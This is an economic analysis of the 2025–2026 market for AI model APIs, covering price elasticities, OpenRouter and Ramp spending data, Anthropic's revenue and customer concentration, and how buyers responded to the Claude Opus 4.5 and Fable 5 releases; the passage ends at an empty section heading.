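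When closed models do lose customers over price, they seem to lose them mainly to other closed models. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk 2026), a student paper at New York University, covers 53 models over 27 weeks up to February 2026. When one model's price rose, use of another model in the same group (open or closed) responded about 15 times as strongly as use of a model in the other group. This suggests that a leading lab's prices depend more on the next-best closed lab than on open-weight models. However, Lisk chose the two groups in advance, and his data end just as Chinese models were gaining share among US companies.

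### Who leads, and for how long

The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of all tokens, and none of them had existed in February. Labs didn't hold the lead for long either. Anthropic reached 50% of tokens early in the year, Google passed 40% by midyear, and xAI took the lead after releasing Grok Code Fast 1. These shares are a poor guide to which labs were earning money, because of giveaways like xAI's.

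Programming was more stable. Anthropic received more than 60% of the spending on it for most of the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, and only dropped below that in mid-November 2025. These figures exclude xAI because it had given its model away. Demirer and colleagues describe programmers moving from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, soon after each release. Anthropic kept these customers by replacing each model before they had much reason to leave.

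For most work, buyers chose models that scored below the best one available. On Demirer and colleagues' scale, the best model in December 2025 scored above 0.7, but 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. The models used averaged 0.51 for programming, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. This pattern would be expected if usefulness thresholds varied widely between jobs and buyers stopped paying for more quality once a model was good enough. Such varied thresholds would make a sudden jump in total demand less likely.

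Translation also shows that a seller can dominate without a lead in quality. The models used for translation were the least capable of any category and among the cheapest, yet the category's Herfindahl-Hirschman index was nearly 8,000, which means that one lab supplied almost 90% of the tokens. Perhaps a few large customers happened to choose the same cheap model. A high market share therefore doesn't by itself show that the leader has passed a threshold that its rivals haven't.

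### What the price elasticities measure

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1%. Demirer and colleagues estimated it by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. Their preferred estimate is −1.11, so a host that cuts its price by 10% can expect to sell about 12% more tokens and earn about 1% more revenue.

This figure can't measure how buyers respond to quality, because every host in the comparison runs the same model. The comparison uses a single model because better models usually cost more, so comparing different ones would mix up the effects of quality and price. Measuring how much an extra point of reliability is worth would require a comparison in which reliability varies at a constant price.

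It also doesn't show how much new work a price cut creates. Many of the extra tokens come from other hosts, and some of that switching is automatic because OpenRouter's software often picks the host and favours cheap ones. Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity for the whole market to be substantially smaller in the short run. Over several years, low prices could still lead firms to find many more uses for AI.

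An elasticity of about one is surprisingly low for identical products. If customers had compared prices carefully, a host that undercut the others by 10% should have won most of the business. Hosts differ in speed and how they handle data, but some customers probably never check for a cheaper one. This makes inertia a more plausible explanation for the retention curves.

Aubakirova and colleagues reached a seemingly very different result. In their data, a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use, and they conclude that demand is relatively inelastic. They got this figure by fitting a line to a plot of each model's price against its use, without adjusting for quality.

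Comparing price and use across models can hide the effect of price when better models cost more. Suppose one model costs ten times as much as another, and is so much better that it would get ten times the use if both cost the same. With a true elasticity of −1, the higher price cuts its use to a tenth, so the two models get equal use. On a plot of use against price, the line between them is flat, as if buyers didn't care about price. Demirer and colleagues' estimates show the same problem on a smaller scale. Their elasticity is −0.55 when they don't adjust for which model a host is running, and −1.08 when they do.

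The table converts the estimates into the effect of a 10% price cut. It includes an estimate from Lisk, who grouped each lab's models into broad tiers because the prices of individual models hardly ever changed.

| Study | What it compares | Extra tokens from a 10% lower price |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models, not adjusted for quality | 0.5–0.7% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of open-weight models, not adjusted for which model | 6% |
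| Lisk | Tiers of each lab's models, partly adjusted for quality | 9% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open-weight model | 12% |

The first and last rows can both be right, because they measure different things. Neither gives the elasticity that a leading lab faces when it sets the price of a new model. Lisk comes closest, but his estimate depends on how much use he assumes takes place outside OpenRouter. Assuming a smaller market changes his elasticity from −0.78 to −1.10. Labs made larger price cuts in 2026, which may eventually allow better estimates.

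### One model or several?

Fradkin found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. But an app can have many users who choose models separately. For example, a coding assistant that lets each programmer choose a model could send requests to ten models even if no programmer ever used more than one.

In Azure's records, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to almost half in mid-2025. Most of these firms still used one model for over 90% of their work, which suggests to Demirer and colleagues that they were mainly experimenting. But a substantial minority used a second model for at least 15% of their work.

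If that was typical, few firms were dividing their work in a way that would take short jobs away from a leader. However, Azure sold few popular models apart from OpenAI's at the time, so a firm that bought GPT-4o from Microsoft and Claude from Amazon would have appeared to use only one model. Axios reported a boom in routing software in 2026, driven by worries about the cost of AI, so firms may divide their work more now.

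### Which patterns point to thresholds?

A usefulness threshold would lead to quick adoption of a better model, but so would any improvement at the same price. A programmer who already finds Claude 3.7 Sonnet useful would still have good reason to switch to a slightly better model that costs the same. Only a threshold would cause a sudden influx of people who had little use for any model before. The OpenRouter studies don't report such an influx after a more reliable model came out at an unchanged price.

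The loyalty of early users is less closely tied to thresholds than the glass slipper account suggests. A threshold can explain why buyers adopt a model, but they need some other reason to stay once a rival has caught up. Ordinary differences in quality could produce the same retention curves if heavy users try the best models first and are slow to switch.

The price gap between open and closed models fits several explanations equally well, and turnover among the leaders mostly shows that buyers like better or cheaper models. Neither pattern requires demand to jump at a particular level of reliability. Anthropic's long lead in programming best fits the threshold argument, because programming buyers used the most capable models on average and one lab received most of their money. But a steady preference for somewhat better code would also explain that lead.

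The account-level records that Borri and colleagues used could help separate these explanations. A researcher could check how much the heavy early users of Claude 4 Sonnet had previously spent on other models. If many had spent almost nothing, the model probably made new work worthwhile for them, whereas if nearly all had been using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they were upgrading. The same records would show whether the newcomers left when a rival offered similar reliability for less. Some newcomers would have already used models outside OpenRouter, so the researcher would also need to ask a sample of them about their earlier use.

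## What businesses spend and whom they pay

Most businesses pay an AI lab directly or buy its models through a cloud provider, rather than using a marketplace like OpenRouter. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and handles invoices for US businesses, uses data on its customers' payments to estimate how many firms pay for AI and which labs they pay. It publishes these estimates monthly as the Ramp AI Index.

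Ramp's customers lean towards technology companies, so the index probably overstates how common AI is in the wider economy. It counts a firm with a single $20 subscription the same as a firm that spends $1 million a month. It may also miss a business that buys Claude through Amazon, or one that gets Gemini as part of its Google office software.

### How many firms pay each lab

Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), which used Ramp's data. The table shows later figures from two editions of Ramp's index, *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), the second of which is by Ramp's lead economist. The May and September figures come from subtracting each edition's monthly changes from its reported figures.

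| Month in 2026 | Edition | Firms paying Anthropic | Firms paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | June data | 41.0% | 39.6% |
| June | June data | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| September | November edition | 43.7% | 40.6% |
| October | November edition | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Ramp appears to revise past months, so comparisons within one edition are safer than comparisons between the two editions. In the November edition, Anthropic's lead grew from 3.1 to 4.2 percentage points in a month. Even so, the two labs have similar numbers of customers, and many firms pay both.

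In October, 56.8% of firms paid for AI, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. At least 28.6% therefore paid both, which is half of the firms that bought AI, 64% of Anthropic's customers and 70% of OpenAI's. The overlap is larger if some firms paid only other suppliers.

In October, 6.3% of firms paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, up 2.2 points from September. The share of firms paying for any AI rose by only one point. Unless many firms stopped paying for AI that month, more than half of SpaceXAI's new customers must already have been paying another lab. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't lose customers overall, so most of these firms seem to have added SpaceXAI without dropping another supplier.

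Anthropic's share rose 1.1 points, about as much as overall adoption, while OpenAI's stayed flat. Nearly all first-time buyers may have chosen Anthropic, but the figures would be the same if many had chosen OpenAI while an equal number of its old customers left.

Ramp's June data also covers model-serving platforms, which give firms access to many models, including open-weight and Chinese ones. Only 5.8% of AI-buying firms paid for such a platform, up from 4.5% in January. Of these platform customers, 93.2% also paid Anthropic, 85.8% paid OpenAI and 96.4% paid at least one of the two, so 82.6% paid both. Their median AI bill in June was $248 per employee, 23 times that of the median AI-buying firm.

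Ramp concludes that cheap models don't appear to be replacing the leading labs. Customer counts aren't enough to show this, because a firm that moved 90% of its work to an open-weight model would still count as a customer of Anthropic. The high spending of the firms that use cheap models is better evidence that they use them for additional work, although they might have spent even more without them.

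### A few firms supply most of the money

In October, the top 1% of businesses accounted for 80% of what Ramp's customers paid OpenAI and Anthropic. On average, a firm in the top 1% therefore paid the two labs about 400 times as much as a firm outside it. Kharazian describes the top group as mostly technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital.

In October, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, less than a $20 monthly subscription. The median was $801 among the top 10% of firms and $10,200 among the top 1%. At that rate, the median firm in the top 1% would spend over $120,000 per employee a year, as much as a professional's salary.

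Firms with bills that large have good reason to compare prices. Switching to a provider that charged 10% less would save a firm with 50 employees $51,000 a month, enough to recover a one-time switching cost of $10,000 in about six days. Very large companies may care less. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but that in the third quarter these payments were less than 0.1% of the companies' total expenses. For most of them, a 10% saving on models probably isn't worth a manager's attention.

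The concentration of spending also makes a jump in demand more plausible. Total demand could rise sharply even if only the few hundred firms with the most work to give to models had similar usefulness thresholds. These firms have a lot in common. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, so a small improvement in coding could greatly increase the labs' revenue even if most firms noticed no difference. The same firms could also cut back together if investors became less willing to fund them.

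Customer support is the best candidate for a recent jump. Its share of the assigned spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Perhaps models became reliable enough over the summer to answer customers' questions, and many firms started using them at about the same time. But lower prices could have had the same effect, especially since Kharazian expects support teams to choose fast, cheap models over the most capable ones. Because spending is so concentrated, a few large companies launching chatbots could also account for much of the increase. Data on how many firms' support teams started buying, and which models they chose, would help separate these explanations.

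Most of the money still goes to the best models. Claude Opus, Claude Fable, GPT Sol and GPT Astra took 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% in September. Their share of tokens was probably much smaller, because they cost more than other models. Their share of spending shows that buyers will pay for a frontier model, but not that they need a particular lab's model, since the four come from two rival labs.

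### AI use on Sundays

A buyer who trusts a model enough to stop checking its work could let it run day and night. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, checked for this by looking at which days Ramp's customers use tokens. If use were spread evenly over the week, 14.3% would fall on Sundays. Sunday's share instead fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card transactions.

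Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours. This suggests that many firms find models useful with checking but don't yet trust them to run without it. Sunday's share even fell in a year when models became able to do much longer tasks, though that might only mean that ordinary companies now make up more of the total relative to start-ups whose staff work at weekends.

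However, the data are consistent with a good deal of unsupervised work. If agents working alone use tokens evenly through the week, and only 3% of supervised use falls on a Sunday, then those agents could account for 29% of all tokens. If no supervised use falls on a Sunday, that share could be as high as 44%.

Unsupervised agents may also be busiest during the working week, because that's when their work arrives. An agent that answers customers' emails is busiest when customers write, and one that reviews code is busiest when programmers submit it. A model can also finish in hours what would take a person a week, so an agent that starts on Friday afternoon may have nothing left to do by Sunday. In that case, the agent is limited by a lack of people to assign new work, which greater reliability wouldn't fix by itself.

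If few firms have stopped checking models' work, the leading lab has yet to benefit from the greater weight buyers put on reliability once they stop. A small lead could therefore become more valuable as firms begin to trust models to work unchecked.

### Lower prices, but little extra spending

The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell by 21% in October, while their AI spending rose by only 1.65%, so they got roughly 29% more tokens. Twelve such months would cut the price by 94%, although a single month may not be typical.

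An average price can fall because labs charge less or because buyers move to cheaper models. A move from frontier models to much cheaper ones can't explain October's fall, because the frontier models' share of spending went up. For example, if frontier tokens had cost $10 per million and all others $1 in both months, the change in shares would have raised the average price by 4%. So the average must have fallen among the frontier models, among the others, or both. Some of that fall could still come from buyers choosing the cheaper frontier models. Agents may also be rereading the same files more often, which would lower the average because labs charge less for repeated input.

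List prices have come down. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Its successor, Fable 5.2, is 20% cheaper, and OpenAI has matched that price. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, down from $25 for Opus 4.6.

Ramp saw no broad price cuts in its June data, and thought this was partly because the American labs were losing few business customers. By that reasoning, the later cuts suggest that competition has become more serious. Buyers had been complaining for some time. Matt Rogers, the head of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating."

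October's figures fit competition better than they fit a leader with strong pricing power. When a price cut leaves revenue almost unchanged, a lab has to process many more tokens for about the same money. A lab without close rivals would have little reason to make such a cut, even if computing costs had fallen, because it could earn about as much at the old price while processing fewer tokens. The main exception is a lab that expects low prices now to create much more demand later. When labs compete, each has to cut its price to keep customers from leaving, even if the labs as a group gain nothing.

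The spending figures also show no clear sign that one lab was pulling ahead. Ramp's customers spent 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens in October than in September, and 0.5% more on Anthropic's. Engineering teams' spending has fallen since the summer, though their use has risen. The median firm in the top 1% spent 9% more per employee in October while total spending rose far less, so some of the very largest spenders may have cut back.

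Sacra reports that Anthropic estimates price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.4% of what revenue would have been without them. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. On this estimate, it would have grown by 52% in the third quarter at the old prices, so the price cuts explain only a small part of the slowdown.

How much the price cuts cost Anthropic depends on how much extra use they attracted. If the $600 million is the price reduction multiplied by the tokens sold in the third quarter, it overstates the loss, because customers would have bought fewer tokens at the old prices. If the price elasticity was near the −1.11 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for hosts of open-weight models, the cuts would not have reduced revenue, though Anthropic would still have had to pay for the additional computing.

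The cuts may have mattered more for profit. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. Its figures use fuller accounts than the earlier reports that gave 11%. An extra $600 million of revenue, with no change in costs, would have raised the third-quarter margin to about 18%. But Anthropic mostly blames its short-term computing contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion under these contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones.

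When a leading lab with pricing power runs short of computing, it can usually raise its prices and let the least interested customers go. Anthropic instead rented expensive computers and cut its prices. It may have feared losing customers to OpenAI, or thought new customers would be worth much more later. Either way, it doesn't seem to have believed it could charge a lot more without consequences.

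Anthropic still earns far more on each token than it spends on the computing for it, if Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for serving customers in the first half of 2026 is right. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to set its prices with Anthropic's margin in mind. He calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The figure rose to 58 cents in the third quarter. These figures include computing for research and training, so they are a better measure of whether Anthropic can pay its bills than of its profit on each sale.

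The frontier labs seem to have some pricing power relative to makers of cheaper models, since businesses still buy frontier models when they could use a Chinese open-weight model for much less. The frontier labs have less pricing power relative to each other, as one would expect when two labs have models of similar quality.

### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic disclosed much more about its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, and in a November amendment. According to Rijo, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months. About 1,900 of them had brought in over $1 million, and about 250 over $10 million.

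According to Sacra, the customers who spent more than $100,000 supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue over those 12 months, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid around $230 each. Anthropic's revenue also comes mostly from large buyers in Ramp's data, though the two sources measure concentration differently.

Anthropic depends less on any one customer than it used to. In 2025 each of its two largest customers supplied 12% of revenue, according to McEachran. In the first nine months of 2026 no customer supplied more than 10%, and the five largest together supplied about 25%. Those five still paid an average of almost $1.7 billion each over the nine months. If one of them moved its work to another lab, that would affect revenue more than the third-quarter price cuts did. According to the filing, some customers'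 share of revenue may grow again.

Fried reports that 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts think much of that revenue came from distillation, in which another developer trains a model on a huge number of Claude's answers. If they are right, Anthropic earned part of its revenue by helping its competitors catch up.

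### What retention of 900% means

Anthropic reported a net revenue retention of about 900%. By the usual definition, this means that a group of customers now pays about nine times as much in total as the same customers paid a year earlier. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, had estimated the figure at 140% in June, with an upper limit of 170%, and scored the quality of Anthropic's revenue at 9.2 out of 10.

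Revenue retention can be high even when many customers leave, so a high rate doesn't show that customers are locked in. Suppose ten customers each paid $1 million last year. If seven leave and the other three now pay $30 million each, retention is 900%.

High retention can also hide a loss of market share. Suppose a firm spent $100,000 on AI last year, all of it with Anthropic. This year it spends $2 million, of which $900,000 goes to Anthropic and the rest to OpenAI. Retention is again 900%, although Anthropic's share of the firm's spending has fallen from 100% to 45%. This must happen fairly often, given how many of Ramp's customers pay both labs.

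Anthropic's total revenue was about 12.3 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. If the 900% figure covers the same two quarters, customers from the year before supplied about $12.4 billion of the $17.0 billion in revenue, and so accounted for most of the growth. But they would have spent more as models improved even if they had been completely free to leave, because firms everywhere were finding new uses for AI.

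The share of last year's customers who still buy from Anthropic, and the share of their AI budgets that goes to it, would be better evidence of lock-in. Both figures would be most useful for a period when a rival had an equally good model at the same price. The third quarter was fairly close to such a period. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models lost ground to rivals in practical quality during those months, but the company's revenue still grew by 47%. Customers evidently didn't leave en masse, but many firms could still have moved much of their work to OpenAI.

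Contracts don't bind many customers. According to Sacra, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn at the end of September, equal to about two and a half months' revenue at the third quarter's pace. That was 28% more than at the end of June, but sales grew faster. Fried notes that Anthropic owes minimum payments for computing capacity whether or not it uses it. Those obligations could push prices down further if demand is weaker than expected, because a lab that has to pay for computers anyway loses little by selling their time cheaply.

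In its prospectus, Anthropic says it expects its growth to slow, possibly significantly, according to Parekh. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models can take over the work of improving AI. Companies have a legal incentive to list every possible risk in a prospectus, so by themselves these warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic's position is insecure. But they are consistent with a business that has to keep winning the same customers with new models.

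Customers can also leave for reasons other than reliability or price. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, whose software reviews contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a competing product, Claude for Legal.

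## Two model releases compared: Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, at a third of the price of the model it replaced. Many programmers say that coding agents became dependable around then, and Anthropic's annualized revenue grew fivefold over the next few months. In June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model on general sale, at twice the price of its previous best. Businesses bought less of it than many observers had expected. The Opus 4.5 release seems to fit the idea that small gains in reliability can make demand jump, but that idea doesn't by itself explain why demand for Fable 5 was lower than expected.

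### What programmers noticed

On January 4, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) came close to defining a usefulness threshold when he wrote that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had improved only incrementally but had crossed "an invisible capability line", suddenly opening up many harder coding problems.

Willison has collected similar accounts from others. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since." The writer Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, converted a large and awkward data set by himself, a job he would once have charged $350,000 for. Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, tried to make the new models fail by giving them tasks that would have taken him months, but they kept getting the tasks right.

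In *November Inflection* (2026), Martin Fowler gave most of the credit to Opus 4.5 used with Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running coding agents. He quoted another programmer, Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last line of code by hand in late 2025.

These accounts aren't independent, since Fowler quotes Willison. People who noticed no change also had less reason to write about it. The accounts differ on details too. Willison has credited both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with the change, Fowler puts GPT-5.2 in November although it came out in December, and Karpathy dates the change to December.

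Even Willison didn't see a sharp change at first. On the day Anthropic released Opus 4.5, he wrote a post about why new models were getting harder to evaluate, and he didn't call the release an inflection point until January. One would expect such a delay if people have to try a model on many jobs before they know how reliable it is. By January, according to LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026), he was most impressed that the models could keep calling tools for hours without getting worse. They still made mistakes, but he could easily get them to fix those.

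### A lead of a few points

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is here*. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 77.2%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 76.2%. By the independent-steps formula, Opus 4.5 could handle jobs only about 22% longer than Sonnet 4.5 could at the same success rate.

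The improvement may have been greater in everyday use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* quotes an early customer who saw 50–75% fewer errors when the model called tools or built software. If errors per step fell by that much, the model could do jobs two to four times as long. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, so this was probably one of the better results.

Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon was the longest METR had measured at the time. This also suggests that the model was better at long tasks than its benchmark lead implied, at least for people who could tolerate failures, such as programmers with good automatic tests.

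Outside coding, Opus 4.5 wasn't clearly ahead. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 70 on Artificial Analysis' general index of ability, level with GPT-5.1 and behind Gemini 3 Pro's 73. So if coding agents crossed a threshold in late 2025, at least one other lab was close to it.

### Use and revenue afterwards

The change came just after a lull in business adoption of AI. In December 2025, Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported that 45% of businesses had paid for AI in November, no more than in October. Ramp thought adoption would surge again only if the models took another big step forward or if other firms copied the best uses that early adopters had found, and it considered the second more likely.

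The share of firms paying for AI rose from just over 50% in March 2026 to nearly 56% in July, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*. Adoption recovered by only one or two percentage points a month. Some of the recovery may have had little to do with coding, since adoption in retail, construction and manufacturing was already rising in November.

Revenue is a better measure than customer counts for detecting a change among programmers, because most software companies probably paid for AI already. Anthropic often announces its run-rate revenue, which is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. The table combines the figures that Willison (2026) collected with one for July from *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, a *Financial Times* report (Hammond, 2026). The growth rates are approximate because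 the announcements don't give exact dates for every figure.

| Date | Anthropic's run-rate revenue | Growth per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | |
| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion | 37% |
| April 6, 2026 | $30 billion | 55% |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | about 40% |
| July 2026 | $65 billion | 18% |

Anthropic said in February that its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. Tenfold growth a year is about 21% a month, which would have taken the run rate from $9 billion to roughly $21 billion by the middle of May. The actual figure was more than twice that, so growth had sped up.

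A run rate can overstate annual revenue because it assumes that one good month will repeat all year. Willison cites an anonymous consultant's story, reported by Axios, about a client who forgot to limit employees' use of Claude and spent half a billion dollars in a month. That spending alone would add $6 billion to a run rate. But actual revenue also rose quickly. ActuIA's *Anthropic at $965B*, citing CNBC, gives $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and a projected $10.9 billion for the second.

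Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has given one of the few detailed accounts of AI use inside a company. In the 2026 Latent Space interview *Shopify’s AI Phase Transition*, Shopify's chief technology officer, Mikhail Parakhin, showed charts of how many employees used AI tools each day and how many tokens they used. He described December 2025 as a "phase transition", in which small improvements added up to a big change. Use was already growing exponentially, but it grew much faster afterwards. By the time of the interview, almost everyone at the company used at least one AI tool daily, and the number of code changes its programmers merged was growing by 30% a month, up from 10%.

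Parakhin said Shopify in effect pays for unlimited tokens for its employees. A lower price therefore gave them no extra reason to use AI, which makes the figures a fairly good test of whether they found the models more useful. But employees who pay nothing may also use a model for work that isn't worth what the tokens cost. The heaviest users' consumption was growing fastest, which Parakhin found "not ideal". He also said that AI-written code can lead to more bugs in production even when it has fewer per line, because there is so much more of it.

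### Could something else have caused the surge?

The price cut is the most obvious alternative explanation. Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and one customer told Anthropic that earlier Opus models had been "cost prohibitive." If price were the main cause, use of Opus should have jumped within days, and users of OpenAI's models should have noticed no unusual improvement. But the developer Peter Steinberger, quoted by LeadDev, called the step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 "massive", which Anthropic's prices can't explain.

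Opus 4.1 also wouldn't have been much of a bargain at a lower price, since it scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' index, below the 63 of the mid-range Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also raised its usage limits so that Max and Team Premium subscribers got about as many Opus 4.5 tokens as they had previously had with Sonnet. For them, the release was close to a pure gain in reliability at an unchanged price, which is the best kind of release for testing the threshold argument. Anthropic hasn't published figures on how much more those subscribers used Opus.

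Better software is harder to rule out as an explanation, because Anthropic upgraded Claude Code on the same day it released the model. The new version asked clarifying questions and wrote a plan that the user could edit before it started work. If software were the main cause, people who used the same models through other tools should have benefited less, and Shopify's experience partly supports this. Use there grew fastest in tools that don't require the programmer to look at the code, such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and an agent that Shopify built itself. It grew more slowly in tools built into code editors, such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, even though both offered Opus 4.5.

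Use of several companies' agents grew rapidly at the same time, so one upgrade to Claude Code can't have been the whole cause. More likely, the models became good enough to be worth using in software that runs tests, spots errors and tries again. That would still be a usefulness threshold, but a lab would find it harder to keep customers who depend on such software, because rivals can build it too.

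OpenAI's progress at the same time fits the programmers' accounts well. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within a week of Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.2 in December. But if both labs crossed the threshold, both should have gained a lot of revenue. Hammond reports that OpenAI had a sluggish start to 2026, and that its annualized revenue had grown 35% since the start of the third quarter, to more than $40 billion by late August. That implies around $30 billion at the end of June, and Anthropic had passed $47 billion well before then.

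One lab thus took most of the growth, even though users thought both models had crossed the usefulness threshold. This looks like winner-take-most, but a three-point benchmark lead doesn't seem enough to explain it. Claude Code's reputation may have mattered, or Opus 4.5 may have been better in ways that benchmarks didn't measure.

The attention the models got over Christmas surely helped as well. Willison told LeadDev that part of the excitement came from people playing with the models over the holiday, and Fowler makes the same point about programmers who were normally too busy. Anthropic also doubled usage limits over the holiday, according to an engineer at Stripe who spent his break on a project he had long wanted to do (StaffEng's *I Haven't Opened an IDE Since November*). But Anthropic's revenue grew fastest between February and April, whereas attention alone should have produced a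 burst of use that faded once people went back to work.

People may have needed free time over the holiday to find out what the models could do, which could explain why the surge came some weeks after the models were released. Fashion could also have kept spending high. In the Shopify interview, the host mentioned Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's suggestion that an engineer paid $200,000 a year should be using about $100,000 worth of tokens. If managers take that seriously, token use will rise whether or not the work improves.

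The revenue growth is also hard to credit to Opus 4.5 alone, because most of it happened after programmers had moved on to newer models. Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 by February, and Shopify later asked its staff not to use anything weaker than Opus 4.6. Perhaps Opus 4.5 made agents useful and companies needed a few months to take advantage, or perhaps each new model made another set of tasks worthwhile. In the second case, demand would have risen quickly over several releases rather than in one jump.

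A threshold still seems the best explanation for what individual programmers reported, because a lower price or a free week doesn't make a model succeed at jobs it used to fail at. It is less clear how much of the extra $38 billion in annualized revenue came from crossing the threshold.

### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. According to Euronews (2026), this was double the price of Claude Opus 4.8, previously Anthropic's best generally available model. Hammond reports that the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over national security concerns, and that the model did not return until July 1.

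Eight days later, OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol on general sale at $5 and $30. The table compares the models, using test results from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026).

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million input and output tokens | $10 and $50 | $5 and $30 | $5 and $25 |
| Artificial Analysis' general index | 59.9 | 58.9 | 55.7 |
| Artificial Analysis' coding agent index | 77.2 | 80 | 72.5 |
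| SWE-Bench Pro (difficult coding tasks) | 80% | 64.6% | 69.2% |
| GDPval-AA rating (professional work) | 1,760 | 1,748 | 1,600 |

Fable was clearly better than Opus 4.8. The GDPval-AA scores imply that graders would prefer Fable's work to Opus 4.8's about 71% of the time, but to Sol's only 52%, assuming the usual scale for such ratings. Fable's lead over Sol was larger on some other tests. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reports that on long office projects, Fable met 56% of the graders' criteria and Sol met 42%. However, Sol was 13 points ahead on Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional tasks.

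The published test results were too mixed for buyers to tell which model would do better on their own work. Sol was also much cheaper to run, at $1.04 per task on Artificial Analysis's general index, about a third of what Fable cost.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in July, Fable made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. Sol made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending on its models. These are shares of each lab's own sales. The two models were closer in dollars, with businesses spending about 75% as much on Fable as on Sol, though Sol was on general sale for only about three weeks of the month.

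Most of Anthropic's customers stayed with older models. Ramp's figures for July, which Willison listed in a post about Hammond's article, put Opus 4.8 at 28.0% of spending and Fable at 8.0%. (The Claude models on the list add up to only 63%, so these are probably shares of spending on all labs' models, which would explain why Fable's figure is lower than 11.4%.) Hammond reports that by late August Fable still accounted for about 11% of spending on Anthropic's models. He describes this as a change from the past, when companies usually chose the most powerful model.

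Fable still brought in substantial revenue. If its share of all Anthropic revenue matched Ramp's 11.4%, Fable was bringing in about $7 billion a year by July, more than three-quarters of the annual rate for the whole company at the end of 2025.

Fable's popularity also depended on who was buying. Vantage, which helps companies track their cloud and AI bills, publishes its customers' spending by model. Its *Model index* for part of August shows Fable with 28.4% of that spending, compared with 31.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 5.7% for Sol. Vantage's customers seem to favour Anthropic's models heavily, so they may be no more typical than Ramp's. Still, a large group of buyers evidently thought Fable was worth the money.

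### Too expensive, or more than buyers needed?

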